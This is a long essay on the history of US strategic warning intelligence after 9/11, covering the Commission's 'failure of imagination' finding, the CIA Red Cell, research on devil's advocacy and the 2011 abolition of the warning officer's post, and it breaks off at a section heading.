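People in several parts of the government had thought of a similar attack before 9/11. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the agencies received a report, which they could not corroborate, that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. Clarke ran a paper exercise that year in which terrorists seized a business jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and they had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

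Other officials considered the idea of a suicide hijacking and set it aside. In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed one among the attacks bin Laden might attempt, but judged it unlikely because they assumed hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide attack "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". Military planners at the command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

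The Commission therefore wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", not merely someone with enough imagination, and it thought the agencies already had one. Practitioners had described to it the methods they had developed since Pearl Harbor, chiefly against the Soviet Union. Nearly all shared four steps, similar to those Patton knew from the Watch Committee's indicator lists.

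| Step | What the Commission found | What the step might have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, or study the problem from their side | The discovery that the plotters needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, which they had never had |
| Identify indicators | The center had none for this kind of attack | A list that included terrorist suspects learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators |
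| Collect intelligence on the indicators | Nobody told collectors to look for them | Attention to an FBI report of July 2001 about flight training in Arizona |
| Adopt defences | Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analysed the defences on board aircraft | Stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists and new instructions for crews |

Each step depends on the one before it. In August 2001 the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. Officials briefed George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warning, because nobody had worked out beforehand why flying lessons might matter. The Commission concluded that the methods for preventing surprise "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

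An example with invented figures shows why a good indicator might have helped. Suppose 20,000 foreigners train as pilots in the United States in a year, and four of them are plotters. Anyone who treats every foreign student as a suspect will be right once in 5,000 times. Now suppose two of the plotters, and one in a thousand of the other students, ask to practise on large jets without the usual experience. This indicator picks out about 22 people, including two plotters, and investigators could interview them all.

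The weak point in the Commission's case is that the example depends on somebody having already chosen the right kind of attack to study. The Commission applied the four steps to the one method it knew al-Qaeda had used, which is the sort of bias Chan had found in retrospective studies of surprise. In the 1990s an analyst would have had equally good reasons to study truck bombs, explosives in luggage or attacks from boats, and each would have needed its own indicators. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when threat reports numbered in the tens of thousands or more.

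The Commission noted an important exception to its verdict, which was that analysts had regularly applied the old methods to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The methods could therefore be used against a terrorist group, but the analysts using them were preparing for a different kind of attack from those of September 11.

A correct idea might also have gone no further than the office that received it. Six or seven security experts formed a red team in the strict sense in 1995, playing the adversary and repeatedly smuggling weapons and explosives past the screeners who guarded American airliners. Micah Zenko, a researcher who wrote a book about red teams, told Haass in a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations that the team had reported the weaknesses to the FAA, which did little to make the airline industry correct them.

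### Whether the reforms matched the diagnosis

The Commission's main proposals on intelligence were a single director over all the agencies and a national center for counterterrorism. Congress adopted versions of both in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The new Director of National Intelligence took over leadership of the agencies from the head of the CIA, who now ran only the CIA.

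The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long argued that these proposals did not follow from what the Commission had found. If analysts had failed to imagine an attack, or had imagined it and done nothing, a new director would not obviously make them do better. They compared the reform with the creation of the secretary of defense to coordinate the armed services. Nearly four decades later, Congress found the services as quarrelsome as ever and passed another reform, which Rovner and Long thought had at best turned open competition into bargaining over shares of the budget. They also feared that calls for more imagination, together with a large increase in money and staff, would make it harder to set priorities among threats. They preferred to improve analysis itself, and accepted that the gains would be small.

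Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on the reforms, argued that the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of centralisation. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his book, he also thought the Commission had neglected existing scholarship on surprise attack. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a short congressional testimony, accepts the need for more imagination but cautions that good intelligence also takes judgment, common sense and a sound use of resources.

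The political scientist Amy Zegart claimed that the agencies had suffered an "adaptation failure" after the Cold War, which left them unprepared for terrorism. She debated this claim with Rovner and Long in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006). Her diagnosis makes a stronger case for reorganisation, because if old organisations could not adjust to a new enemy, changing them was at least a relevant response.

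Some defenders of the law have conceded part of the criticism. An essay from the Hoover Institution grants that the largest reforms did not necessarily follow from the lessons of the attacks, but considers them necessary anyway. It mentions other agencies' old complaint that the head of the CIA was also in charge of them. *Evolution of Intel Reform*, an insider's account from 2012, likewise treats the basic choice as how much managerial authority to centralise and where to put it. In *Intelligence Reform*, Hadley, Allen and McLaughlin maintain that if the government had not carried out the reform then, it would have to do so now.

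Rovner and Long's criticism is strongest on imagination and weaker on management, another of the failures the Commission named. In January 2000 the CIA followed two future hijackers to Kuala Lumpur and lost them in Bangkok. The National Security Agency had information in its database that would have helped to identify one of them, but it saw its job as answering requests, and nobody made one. No one alerted the FBI or the immigration service, and the two men landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. When the Commission asked who had been responsible for managing the case, one answer was that everybody had been. A director with authority over several agencies might plausibly correct that confusion over responsibility, but would be less useful in deciding which of many imaginable attacks deserved a list of indicators. The argument over the reforms has continued, and in August 2026 the House Intelligence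 Committee set out to evaluate them again in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*.

### The legal duty to consider alternatives

One short section of the 2004 law did address the failure of imagination. It required the Director of National Intelligence to establish a process for alternative analysis, which the law also calls red-team analysis, and to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried it out "as appropriate". Other sections required the director to appoint people responsible for the quality and objectivity of analysis.

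This was a weak duty because the director could decide when alternative analysis was appropriate and could comply by giving one official the responsibility. The law did not require a standing unit or oblige any policymaker to read the results.

In March 2005 a second inquiry, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, gave advice on how to carry out the duty. It had examined a different kind of mistake, a false alarm that helped to justify a war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the agencies had judged that Saddam Hussein possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme, but he had no such weapons. In the *Analysis* chapter of its report, the commission blamed poor reasoning and a failure to admit how little the agencies knew. It thought the most damaging weakness was that analysts had not told readers when they lacked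 the information to support a judgment.

Part of the cause was the daily workload, as Grabo had complained a generation earlier. A 1994 study had found that analysts spent two hours each day scanning 200 to 300 documents to find something worth writing about. One Iraq analyst told the commission that he had become so busy with current reporting that he stopped reading his own daily intelligence. He left that to a junior colleague who knew nothing about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and chose whatever seemed of interest. The commission wanted a research unit in the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces national estimates, whose analysts would have no daily deadlines. At least half of them would be on loan from other agencies, typically for two years.

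The commission favoured dissent but opposed making a special office solely responsible for it. It argued that such an office would develop its own biases and would risk losing credibility over time, which would discourage good analysts from working there. The commission recommended assigning the task of red team or devil's advocate to particular people or offices case by case, and teaching alternative analysis in the first course that every analyst takes. This was close to the model in which every analyst is a warning analyst. The CIA was already moving that way. After the mistake over Iraq, it published a handbook of techniques for testing assumptions and required all its analysts to take a two-day course on using them.

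The predicted loss of credibility resembles the cry-wolf effect, since readers would learn to discount people who always object. The commission cited no dissenting office that had lost credibility this way. In the same passage, it praised a CIA office that wrote only speculative papers, some of which contradicted the agreed view. The prediction and the praise are consistent because that office was never meant to be the only source of dissent.

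### The CIA Red Cell

That office was the Red Cell, then three and a half years old. On the evening of 12 September 2001, White House officials were sure that al-Qaeda had planned further attacks, and Tenet decided to form a group of contrarians to think about what those attacks might be. According to an account of the founding reproduced on the blog Isegoria, his instructions were: "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable." Jami Miscik, a senior manager of the CIA's analysts, set up the unit the next morning with two experienced colleagues.

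CyberWire's *The Red Cell* quotes Tenet as wanting people who would take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". Most members came from the CIA's analytic directorate, and some from other agencies on temporary tours. Mark Henshaw, who later wrote a novel about the unit, served in it for three years.

Temporary tours address one of the 2005 commission's objections, because an analyst who will soon return to an ordinary desk doesn't have to make a career of disagreeing. The tours also make the unit very different from the staff with a long memory that Grabo wanted. A team with changing members will lose track of old fragments of evidence, but it can look at a subject without years of attachment to one explanation.

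The unit first focused on terrorism and later wrote about most regions and subjects. Haass, who was running the State Department's policy planning staff when the unit started, told Zenko that the CIA had "set aside a bunch of analysts" to dream up ways enemies could cause the United States major problems.

The Red Cell is freer than the Watch Committee was, because it does not have to clear its memos with the offices that cover the subject. As a result, its memos carry only the unit's own authority. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) reported that the memos were meant "to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment." A regional office can let a Red Cell memo go out without giving up its own position, which makes the arrangement easier for everyone to accept.

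### A memo from February 2010

Two Red Cell memos from 2010 are publicly available. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a set of teaching notes for Zenko's book, recommends both as models for students. One, dated 11 March, is about keeping European support for the war in Afghanistan and is subtitled "Why Counting on Apathy Might Not Be Enough". The other, dated 5 February, is the CIA Red Cell's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (2010). WikiLeaks published it that August.

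The February memo is three pages long and classified secret. A box on the first page explains that the director of the CIA's analysts told the unit to take a "pronounced 'out-of-the-box' approach" to the full range of subjects, and gives telephone numbers for comments. The memo opens with the observation that American officials had concentrated on terrorists who attacked the United States and had thought less about Americans who attacked people elsewhere.

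The paper then shows that such attacks were neither new nor confined to Muslims. Its examples include David Headley, a Pakistani-American who did surveillance for the 2008 Mumbai attack, which killed more than 160 people, and Baruch Goldstein, a Jewish doctor from New York who killed 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron in 1994. It also describes the money that Irish-Americans sent to the Irish Republican Army.

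The rest of the memo considers what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as a source of terrorists. Other governments might ask for information on American suspects, or for the suspects themselves. If Washington refused, they might stop handing over people it wanted. In an extreme case, they might secretly seize an American on American soil.

The United States had pressed other countries to accept the secret transfer of suspects, and the memo presents a hypothetical in which the United States receives the same demand. An official who had worked on those transfers for years might well not have considered this possibility.

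The evidence for the central claim is thin, however. The memo cites Italy's arrest warrants for American agents who had abducted an Egyptian cleric, and a German court's acquittal of a man accused of involvement in the 2001 attacks after Washington refused to let a prisoner testify. Both cases show allies objecting to American methods rather than reacting to terrorism by Americans. The Irish case is more relevant because, according to the memo, Washington acted against the fundraisers only after repeated British requests and after Britain had supported the American bombing of Libya. This suggests that a foreign government with a grievance of this kind can get its way if it has done the United States a favour.

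The memo says that al-Qaeda "undoubtedly" recognised the value of American recruits and had "surely" noticed how easily Headley travelled, but it cites no evidence of what the group's leaders thought. It is more cautious about the future, describing almost everything as something that could or might happen. It gives no probabilities or dates and lists no signs that foreign opinion was changing. It could have included obvious indicators, such as a foreign request for the transfer of an American suspect or a refusal to extradite that cited an attack by an American.

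The Los Angeles Times compared the memo to the musings of a Washington think tank and summed up its conclusion as "It would not be a good thing." The CIA also played down the leak. Both responses were fair to the memo as news, but the unit's purpose was to get a busy official to spend a few minutes on a possibility that nobody else had raised, and a newspaper could not know whether any official had done so.

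### What is known of the Red Cell's effect

The public evidence that Red Cell memos changed decisions is mostly brief endorsements. The 2005 commission wrote that the unit had "proved especially valuable in the context of Libya", but gave its reasons only in the classified version of its report. Libya had agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes, so the memos may have concerned that decision.

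The Council on Foreign Relations teaching notes list the unit's alternative analyses before the May 2011 raid that killed bin Laden as an example of successful red teaming. The main question before the raid was whether the man living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was bin Laden, and an alternative analysis had to consider who else he might be. Although any other explanation was wrong, the analysis could still have been useful, because a president who has heard the best alternatives can order a raid with a better idea of the risk. But it is hard to see what outcome would have counted as a failure, since the unit would have looked prescient if the man had been somebody else.

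The Red Cell does well on access and independence, two measures of a warning unit's influence. The director set it up to disturb senior officials, and it could write what it liked. Its staff has always been small. Little is known about whether anyone acted on its memos.

The Red Cell outlasted the post of warning officer and was still operating in September 2021, twenty years after Tenet created it. Its status in 2026 is less certain because the CIA rarely discusses it in public.

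### Assigned and sincere dissent

A red cell disagrees because it is told to. Psychologists have studied whether assigned disagreement works as well as sincere disagreement, and the best-known experiments are by Charlan Nemeth of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member was openly assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the other members to think more widely about the problem, while the devil's advocate tended to make them think of more reasons for the position they already held.

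One possible explanation is that listeners discount an advocate who doesn't believe what he is saying. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. In one version, the group knew that she agreed with the position she was assigned to argue. Groups with a sincere dissenter still produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Apparently the assigned role weakened the effect of dissent even when the advocate was sincere.

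In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied a different outcome, which was how groups choose further articles to read. They formed some groups from people who had independently reached the same decision and others from people who had not, and gave some of the groups a devil's advocate. Groups tend to choose articles that support the decision they prefer. Real disagreement among the members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

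In an older study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave business students a case to discuss. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus with no organised dissent. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

Together, the experiments suggest that assigned dissent is usually better than none but worse than sincere dissent. They are a limited guide to intelligence work because the participants mostly talked face to face, for a short time, about problems in which they had no stake. An official, by contrast, receives Red Cell memos on paper from people he may never meet, and may read dozens of them over several years.

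Still, readers of the February 2010 memo learn from a box on its first page that the writers were told to be different. If Nemeth's results apply, this makes the argument easier for an official to dismiss, even if the writers believe every word. Recruiting natural contrarians, as Tenet did, may not help much once readers know that the writers are assigned to disagree.

Sincere dissent is better than assigned dissent only where people are willing to offer it, and Zenko explained in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations why they often aren't. Members of a military headquarters may work together for 16 to 20 hours a day towards a single objective, so an officer who questions the plan challenges everyone around him and may seem to put the mission at risk. In such a place, there may be no dissent unless someone is assigned to provide it. Van Heuven and Lang show that some analysts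 and managers will speak up without an assignment, but an agency cannot count on having one of them on the right subject.

### Why a red cell might outlast a warning unit

If a warning unit says an attack is likely this year and none happens, readers may take the warning for a false alarm, fairly or not. A red cell says that something could happen and explains how. A year in which it doesn't happen does not contradict that, so the red cell produces hardly any unconfirmed alarms and faces little risk of the cry-wolf effect.

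By the same reasoning, the drawback of this arrangement is that a leader can never learn from events alone that the unit deserves more attention than he is giving it. He can learn at least a little about a warning unit's quality from its record of alarms, but almost nothing from the record of a unit that writes only about possibilities, because events would contradict neither a good red cell's memos nor a poor one's.

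Counting the surprises that the unit imagined in advance would not solve this problem. A red cell that writes two memos a week will have written about 1,000 after ten years, and one of them will probably look like a prediction of whatever surprise occurs next, so a unit that chose its subjects at random might score nearly as well.

A red cell is also easy to keep for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It costs little, and the analysts on loan to it remain useful elsewhere. It does not compete with the regional offices to give the official judgment, whereas Allen's warning in 1990 contradicted the regional specialists. It is also unlikely to take much of the blame after a surprise, because it is not responsible for preventing one. Having a red cell may also help a director show that his agency considers alternatives, as the 2004 law requires.

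The evidence so far comes from one unit, the Red Cell, which has not yet proved more durable than earlier warning bodies. The Watch Committee lasted a little over 24 years and the post of warning officer almost 33. The Red Cell was 20 years old when it was last reported to be active, and it would have to continue well into the 2030s to outlast the post of warning officer. It also had the advantage of starting on the director's personal order, two days after the 9/11 attacks.

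The Red Cell also does only part of what the Commission asked for. Its memos describe how a surprise might happen, which several officials had already done before September 2001. The Commission complained that nobody had turned the idea of a suicide hijacking into a list of warning signs, told collectors to look for them, or tested the defences. The CIA could require each Red Cell memo to name a few warning signs and an office to watch for them. This would make the memos harder to ignore and give readers something to check, although in most years the signs would either not appear or turn out to be false alarms.

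## 2004–2011: the last years and abolition of the warning officer's post

Kenneth Knight became National Intelligence Officer for Warning in about 2004, as Congress was reorganising the intelligence agencies. He explained how he did the job in *Focused on foresight*, a June 2009 interview with Erdmann and Mendonca for the consulting firm McKinsey. By about 2011 the post no longer existed.

Knight had a staff of six or seven to cover the whole world, close to the six generalists the assistant warning officer had asked for in 1981. If they had divided the world's countries equally, each would have had about thirty. The range of subjects had also grown. During the Cold War, analysts could usually define the bad outcome in advance, such as one country invading another, and watch for signs of it. Knight thought this was still necessary but no longer enough, because many threats now had no government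 or army behind them.

Knight compared two kinds of warning to the work of his father, a Washington policeman. Some warning was like a stakeout, in which officers watch a place where they expect trouble. The rest was like walking the beat and noticing anything that looked out of place. Knight was fairly confident about the first kind, because the agencies had procedures for known threats and usually had people assigned to watch them. He worried more about threats nobody had thought to watch for, and he wanted his staff to find signs of these in the many reports that other offices produced.

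If other people were already watching the known threats, closing Knight's office would not have ended that work. The greater loss would have been a staff with time to look for threats that no one else was responsible for.

### Challenging the experts

Knight's staff knew less than the specialists whose work they questioned. He told them to get used to being "the dumbest guy in the room", since they might work on China one day and Iran two days later. He thought their ignorance could be useful. Experts rise in the agencies because they have a good framework for interpreting their subject, and surprises often happen when that framework stops applying. The expert then has to abandon the ideas he built his career on while a crisis is under way.

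An outsider can ask why an expert believes something without having to give up a belief of his own, as Charles Allen did over Kuwait in 1990. But he may also mistake an ordinary event for an unusual one. Knight admitted that his office caused tension by challenging the experts, and his staff would have needed those experts' cooperation to find out which of their questions were useful.

Knight knew of two remedies for expert bias. One was to train analysts to test their own assumptions, and the agencies had put much effort into this over the previous five or six years. The other was to assume that analysts would always be biased and to create an office to check them, such as his own or a red cell. He thought both had made progress. He scorned analysts who added an alternative assessment to the end of a finished paper and used it to reconfirm what they already thought.

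The interview is weak evidence of the office's influence because Knight gave no example of a warning that changed a decision and did not say how often he saw the president or senior officials.

### Deciding when to warn

Knight worried that warning about everything would devalue his warnings. He and his staff therefore weighed an event's likelihood against the harm it would do, then discussed it with the other agencies. If the possible harm was low or moderate, he was willing to wait for more evidence, which implies that he would warn of a graver event on weaker evidence.

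The reasoning is similar to a leader's when deciding whether to act on an alarm. Suppose each warning uses up one unit of readers' attention and goodwill. A warning is then worth giving if the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm the warning could avert, is greater than one.

| Possible event | Harm a warning could avert | Probability needed to justify a warning | Warnings at that probability with no event following |
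|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of a trade agreement | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Coup in a friendly state | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| War involving an ally | 20 | 5% | 95% |

The rule cuts the number of alarms about minor events, but it also makes warnings about war the least likely to come true, even if the office judges every probability correctly. Leaders will remember those warnings. A warning officer who follows the rule may therefore look reliable on trade and alarmist on war, although he has applied the same standard to both.

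Knight's partial answer was to change the content of warnings. He thought analysts too often made an either-or call, such as whether a foreign leader would lose power, and waited for overwhelming evidence before predicting a change because nobody likes to be wrong. He encouraged people working in warning to report instead whether the risk was increasing or decreasing. If the chance of a coup rises from 5 to 15 to 35 per cent over three months, an analyst who has to choose one outcome will say each month that the leader is safe, while one who reports the risk will tell readers that it has increased sevenfold.

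This gives leaders more time, and the report was not necessarily wrong if the coup does not happen. But if the office reports only that the risk is rising, its warning is almost as hard to check as a Red Cell memo. Readers can learn how good the office is only if it gives numerical estimates and someone keeps a record of them.

Knight also considered who would use a warning. He expected a military commander whose troops were under fire to tolerate risk differently from an official making long-range plans. He judged how confident to be by imagining the perfect information for answering a question and comparing it with what the agencies had or could hope to get.

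Knight believed he had struck a decent balance between misses and false alarms, though he left that for others to judge and joked that he still had his job after five years. His predecessor had told him that if a surprise was big enough, the government would look for somebody to replace him. A warning officer who expects to lose his job over a miss has a reason to warn too often, so Knight's restraint is to his credit. But no public record shows how his warnings turned out, and his own opinion is the only evidence that the balance was right.

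### What is known about the abolition

James Clapper, a retired Air Force general, became Director of National Intelligence in August 2010. The government discontinued the warning officer's role in 2011 and described warning as the mission of all analysts, according to *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a 2018 paper by Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Clapper's office is not known to have given an exact date or an official reason. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which serves the country's senior military officers, also lost its independent warning deputy, according to Proctor's summary of Gentry and Gordon.

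Clapper did explain his wider cuts. On 10 February 2011 he told the House Intelligence Committee that his office would have less money and fewer people, according to *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* (2011), a notice from the Federation of American Scientists. He thought some cuts were probably appropriate after ten years of generous funding. He had decided to reduce or eliminate functions that were neither required by law or executive order nor part of his office's core missions. He would also move some services to other agencies, which would run them on his behalf.

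The warning post would have been vulnerable under this test because it rested on a director's own directive, whereas the 2004 law required alternative analysis. But Clapper would have had to decide that the post was not part of a core mission, and he is not on record as saying so. Abolishing it would also have saved little, since it had so few staff.

Clapper's other reform was to create National Intelligence Managers. Kojm (2015), who chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2009 to 2014, describes the change in *Change and Continuity*. Clapper's predecessors had appointed mission managers for a few countries, including Iran and North Korea. Clapper wanted a manager for every region and major subject, responsible for everything the agencies did on it, including collection, analysis, budgets, personnel and training.

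Some National Intelligence Officers openly opposed the plan because they feared losing their standing and their access to policymakers. Kojm supported it, but persuading the others took a difficult first year, in which officials argued about who would report to whom, who would review analysis, and which organisations to close or repurpose. Under the eventual compromise, the managers wrote strategies for their subjects and evaluated the officers' performance, while the officers continued to lead analysis. A manager could still attend a White House meeting in an officer's place, which some officers resented.

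The managers could have made a warning officer seem redundant. Each was accountable for a subject and could influence collection and analysis, while Knight's predecessors mostly had to persuade other people to act. However, Kojm does not mention the warning post or include warning among the managers' duties, so nothing shows that they formally inherited the post's work. Managers with separate subjects may also miss a threat that falls between those subjects, as analysts of Berlin and of Latin America did before the Cuban missile crisis.

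Budget cuts and reorganisation are plausible explanations for the abolition, but neither is documented as the cause. The National Intelligence Council's staff fell by 6 per cent between 2010 and 2014. During Kojm's chairmanship, however, the council appointed its first intelligence officers for cyber issues and for technology, so it could still add posts for subjects it considered important.

Gentry and Gordon suspect a change of priorities, arguing that the United States largely abandoned strategic warning in favour of current intelligence. Kojm's figures give this some support. Between 2010 and 2014, the council tripled the analysis it produced for senior policy meetings, and short papers became most of its output. The council initiated only a few major papers a year. But it also produced more National Intelligence Estimates than in 2010, so long-term analysis did not disappear.

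It seems less likely that Clapper was personally indifferent to warning. Before his confirmation, he had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had been a warning watch officer in Vietnam. That job was probably closer to tactical warning than to Knight's job, but it suggests that he knew the work.

No evidence connects the abolition with false alarms. No official is known to have complained that Knight or his successors warned too often, and neither Clapper's testimony nor Kojm's account mentions a loss of trust. The cry-wolf effect may have influenced officials privately, but nothing in the public record favors it over the other explanations.

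### The case for making every analyst responsible

An analyst who has followed a country for years knows which sources are reliable and what is normal there, and should be among the first to notice a change. Pat Lang's warning about Kuwait came from an ordinary analytic post. Ordinary analysts had also learned some of the warning specialists' techniques through the training that Knight supported.

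Weinbaum and colleagues report another argument, that a central warning office depends too much on the personality of its head and isolates warning from the offices that cover regions and subjects. The rest of the agencies may then neglect it. Country specialists who know that warning is their job cannot leave it to half a dozen people elsewhere.

With the separate office abolished, officials would no longer have to choose quickly between two competing judgments, as they did over Kuwait. They may find it easier to believe a warning from the office they consult every week. The specialists may be more willing to change their minds if they don't have to concede that an outsider was right. This assumes that the specialists would have raised the alarm without the warning officer.

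The usual reply, which Weinbaum and colleagues also report, is that if everyone is a warning analyst, nobody is accountable when a warning fails. Another difficulty is that an analyst can report every development accurately without giving a warning. Suppose that over a month her daily reports mention unpaid soldiers, rising bread prices and a general's unexplained trip abroad. Each report is correct, but she never says that the government may fall. In 1992 Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, distinguished warning from keeping policymakers informed. He wrote that warning means sounding an alarm and implies that policymakers may need to act.

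Weinbaum and colleagues see reasonable arguments on both sides and think organisation probably matters less than it once did. They care more about whether analysts can collect and interpret digital data and report their findings quickly enough to be useful. This is informed opinion, based on their own experience and existing research rather than a new study. Better data would help either kind of organisation, but somebody would still have to decide when to interrupt a busy official.

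### The case for a separate unit

Gentry and Gordon believe ordinary analysts cannot do strategic warning. They think few people have the temperament for it and that managers are unwilling to support those who try. In their view, the United States damaged its warning capability by abolishing key posts, cutting specialised training and concentrating on current events. They want a small unit of senior analysts that can issue warnings without the normal coordination.

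*Strategic Warning Intelligence*, Philip Shackelford's Air University Press review of Gentry and Gordon's book, describes their preferred arrangement as a hybrid. This is compatible with a small unit because other analysts would keep their own warning duties. Gentry and Gordon want the unit to look for opportunities as well as threats. That might make it more welcome to policymakers who, like David Gompert during the Yugoslav crisis, complain that a warning gives them nothing useful to do.

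Gentry and Gordon both worked in intelligence and together taught a course on strategic warning at the National Intelligence University. They know the subject well but have a professional interest in treating it as a specialism. Their four main case studies, on the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Normandy landings, the Yom Kippur War and the breakup of Yugoslavia, show why warning is hard. All four concern events before 2011, so they cannot show that abolishing the post made warning worse. The Yugoslav case even supports the case for abolition, because the accurate warning came from an ordinary estimate that all the agencies had coordinated.

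Manosevitz, an intelligence officer who has taught analysis, accepts that strategic warning is vital but complains that Gentry and Gordon ignore groupthink and selective evidence. The complaint is serious for a unit that bypasses coordination, because its members would have been chosen partly for taking threats seriously and would be reading one another's work. A specialist who saw a draft might point out that a suspicious troop movement happens every spring, but without coordination he might not see the draft until after the president had.

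Gentry and Gordon's unit could meet this objection without giving every office a veto. It could show a draft to the relevant specialists, give them a day to point out errors and then issue its own judgment with their objections attached. The unit would keep its independence, and its readers would learn why others disagreed. This would delay a warning by a day, which would seldom matter for a threat that was months away.

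Manosevitz also thinks that warnings should go to middle-ranking officials as well as to presidents and cabinet members. These officials often bring decisions to the senior leaders who implement policy. If he is right, direct access to the president is a smaller advantage for a separate unit than it might seem.

Manosevitz's most useful suggestion is to track predictions systematically. Gentry and Gordon want warnings to be right more often, but they dismiss prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Manosevitz replies that nobody can improve the accuracy of analysis without such tracking. Wars are too rare for this to work with war warnings alone, but a unit like Knight's also studies coups, riots and financial crises. Suppose it gives 50 separate events a 20 per cent chance each in one year, and ten of them happen. That result is over 1,000 times more likely if the true chance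 was 20 per cent than if it was 5 per cent. Readers would learn far more about the unit's judgment from that year's forecasts than from decades of war warnings.

The calculation assumes that the events are independent, and a unit that forecasts coups well may still misjudge a nuclear power. Even so, this would be a fairer test than waiting for a war. An agency could also apply it to ordinary analysts to find out whether warning specialists are better.

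### The incentives of ordinary offices

Proctor takes a position between the two camps. He finds no satisfactory evidence that a good warning analyst needs different talents from any other good analyst. He thinks people can learn the habit of looking for unlikely possibilities, and cites research by the psychologist Carol Dweck in support. In principle, then, every analyst could become a warning analyst.

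He is much less optimistic about the offices that employ them. Customers constantly ask about current events, and some offices reward analysts for the number of papers they publish. An analyst who helped to form her office's agreed line will find that line harder to challenge.

Suppose one analyst spends six weeks on a paper about how a stable government might fall, while a colleague writes a dozen short reports on its daily politics. If the government survives the year, the colleague can show a promotion board twelve useful papers, while the first analyst has one that looks mistaken. Even a confident, well-trained analyst could then decide to write short reports the next year. A manager who rewarded the longer paper might change her decision, but more training would not.

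This is the most persuasive argument against relying on ordinary offices, because it doesn't depend on warning specialists being rare or gifted. But it is mostly deduced from how offices work. Proctor draws on the literature and practitioners' experience, and does not compare warnings from offices with different promotion rules.

He also does not think a separate unit would solve the problem. It would probably be better at considering unlikely possibilities, but it would clash with other offices over who is responsible for what. To succeed, it would often need authority over collectors, access to leaders and more receptivity than he considers realistic. His doubts seem consistent with what happened in 1981, when the warning officer could not obtain three positions the director had already approved.

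Proctor suggests keeping specialists who would help other analysts with warning, coordinate their work and occasionally assign them tasks. The agencies already have experts in analytic methods who do something similar, although every analyst is supposed to use sound methods. The specialists would not have to know more about Iran than the Iran analysts, who could not assume that warning was somebody else's job. The plan still depends on managers giving the specialists the authority to interrupt other work, which warning officers had usually lacked.

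### Bringing policymakers into the process

Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and his co-author R. P. Eddy propose moving the office out of the intelligence agencies and into the White House. It would be a small, elite team with a deliberately vague mandate to look for emerging threats across all departments. It could warn without going through the agencies and would work close to decision-makers. Proctor doubts that it could follow a threat through to a crisis, and expects it to face most of the same difficulties as a warning unit inside intelligence. A president might also close such an office more easily than a director could, particularly if its warnings embarrassed him.

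Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee brings senior policy and intelligence officials together. Kojm describes its papers as a mixture of policy and intelligence judgments, usually five to seven pages long. When he arrived in 2009, American estimates averaged 68 pages, and officials told him that senior policymakers would not read them. He set a limit of 20 pages, plus three for the main judgments. He thought the British model was too short for a full estimate and suited to a different system of government.

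The British practice lets some policymakers help make the judgment. Officials who have helped write a warning can hardly claim later that nobody convinced them. But they may also resist concluding that their own policy is failing, which is a reason to keep an independent warning staff as well.

Gentry and Gordon's book also covers Dutch and NATO warning institutions, though Manosevitz notes that it covers the American ones most fully. NATO is a poor test of whether one country needs a separate unit, since it depends heavily on intelligence that its members choose to share. A Dutch unit would be a closer comparison, but the Netherlands has fewer analysts and fewer worldwide commitments than the United States, so a warning there passes through fewer offices. A fair comparison would need a record of which threats each system warned of and which it missed, and no such record is public for Britain,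 the Netherlands or NATO.

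## 2011–2026: United States warning without a central office

The United States kept producing strategic warning after 2011, but no senior official had it as a main duty. The Defense Department kept a warning network. The regional National Intelligence Officers still watched for crises in their areas, and analysts who followed individual countries were now supposed to provide warning too. A small staff in the National Intelligence Council wrote forecasts reaching up to twenty years ahead. This arrangement lasted until 2025, when a new director began to cut it back.

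### The Pentagon's network and its watch conditions

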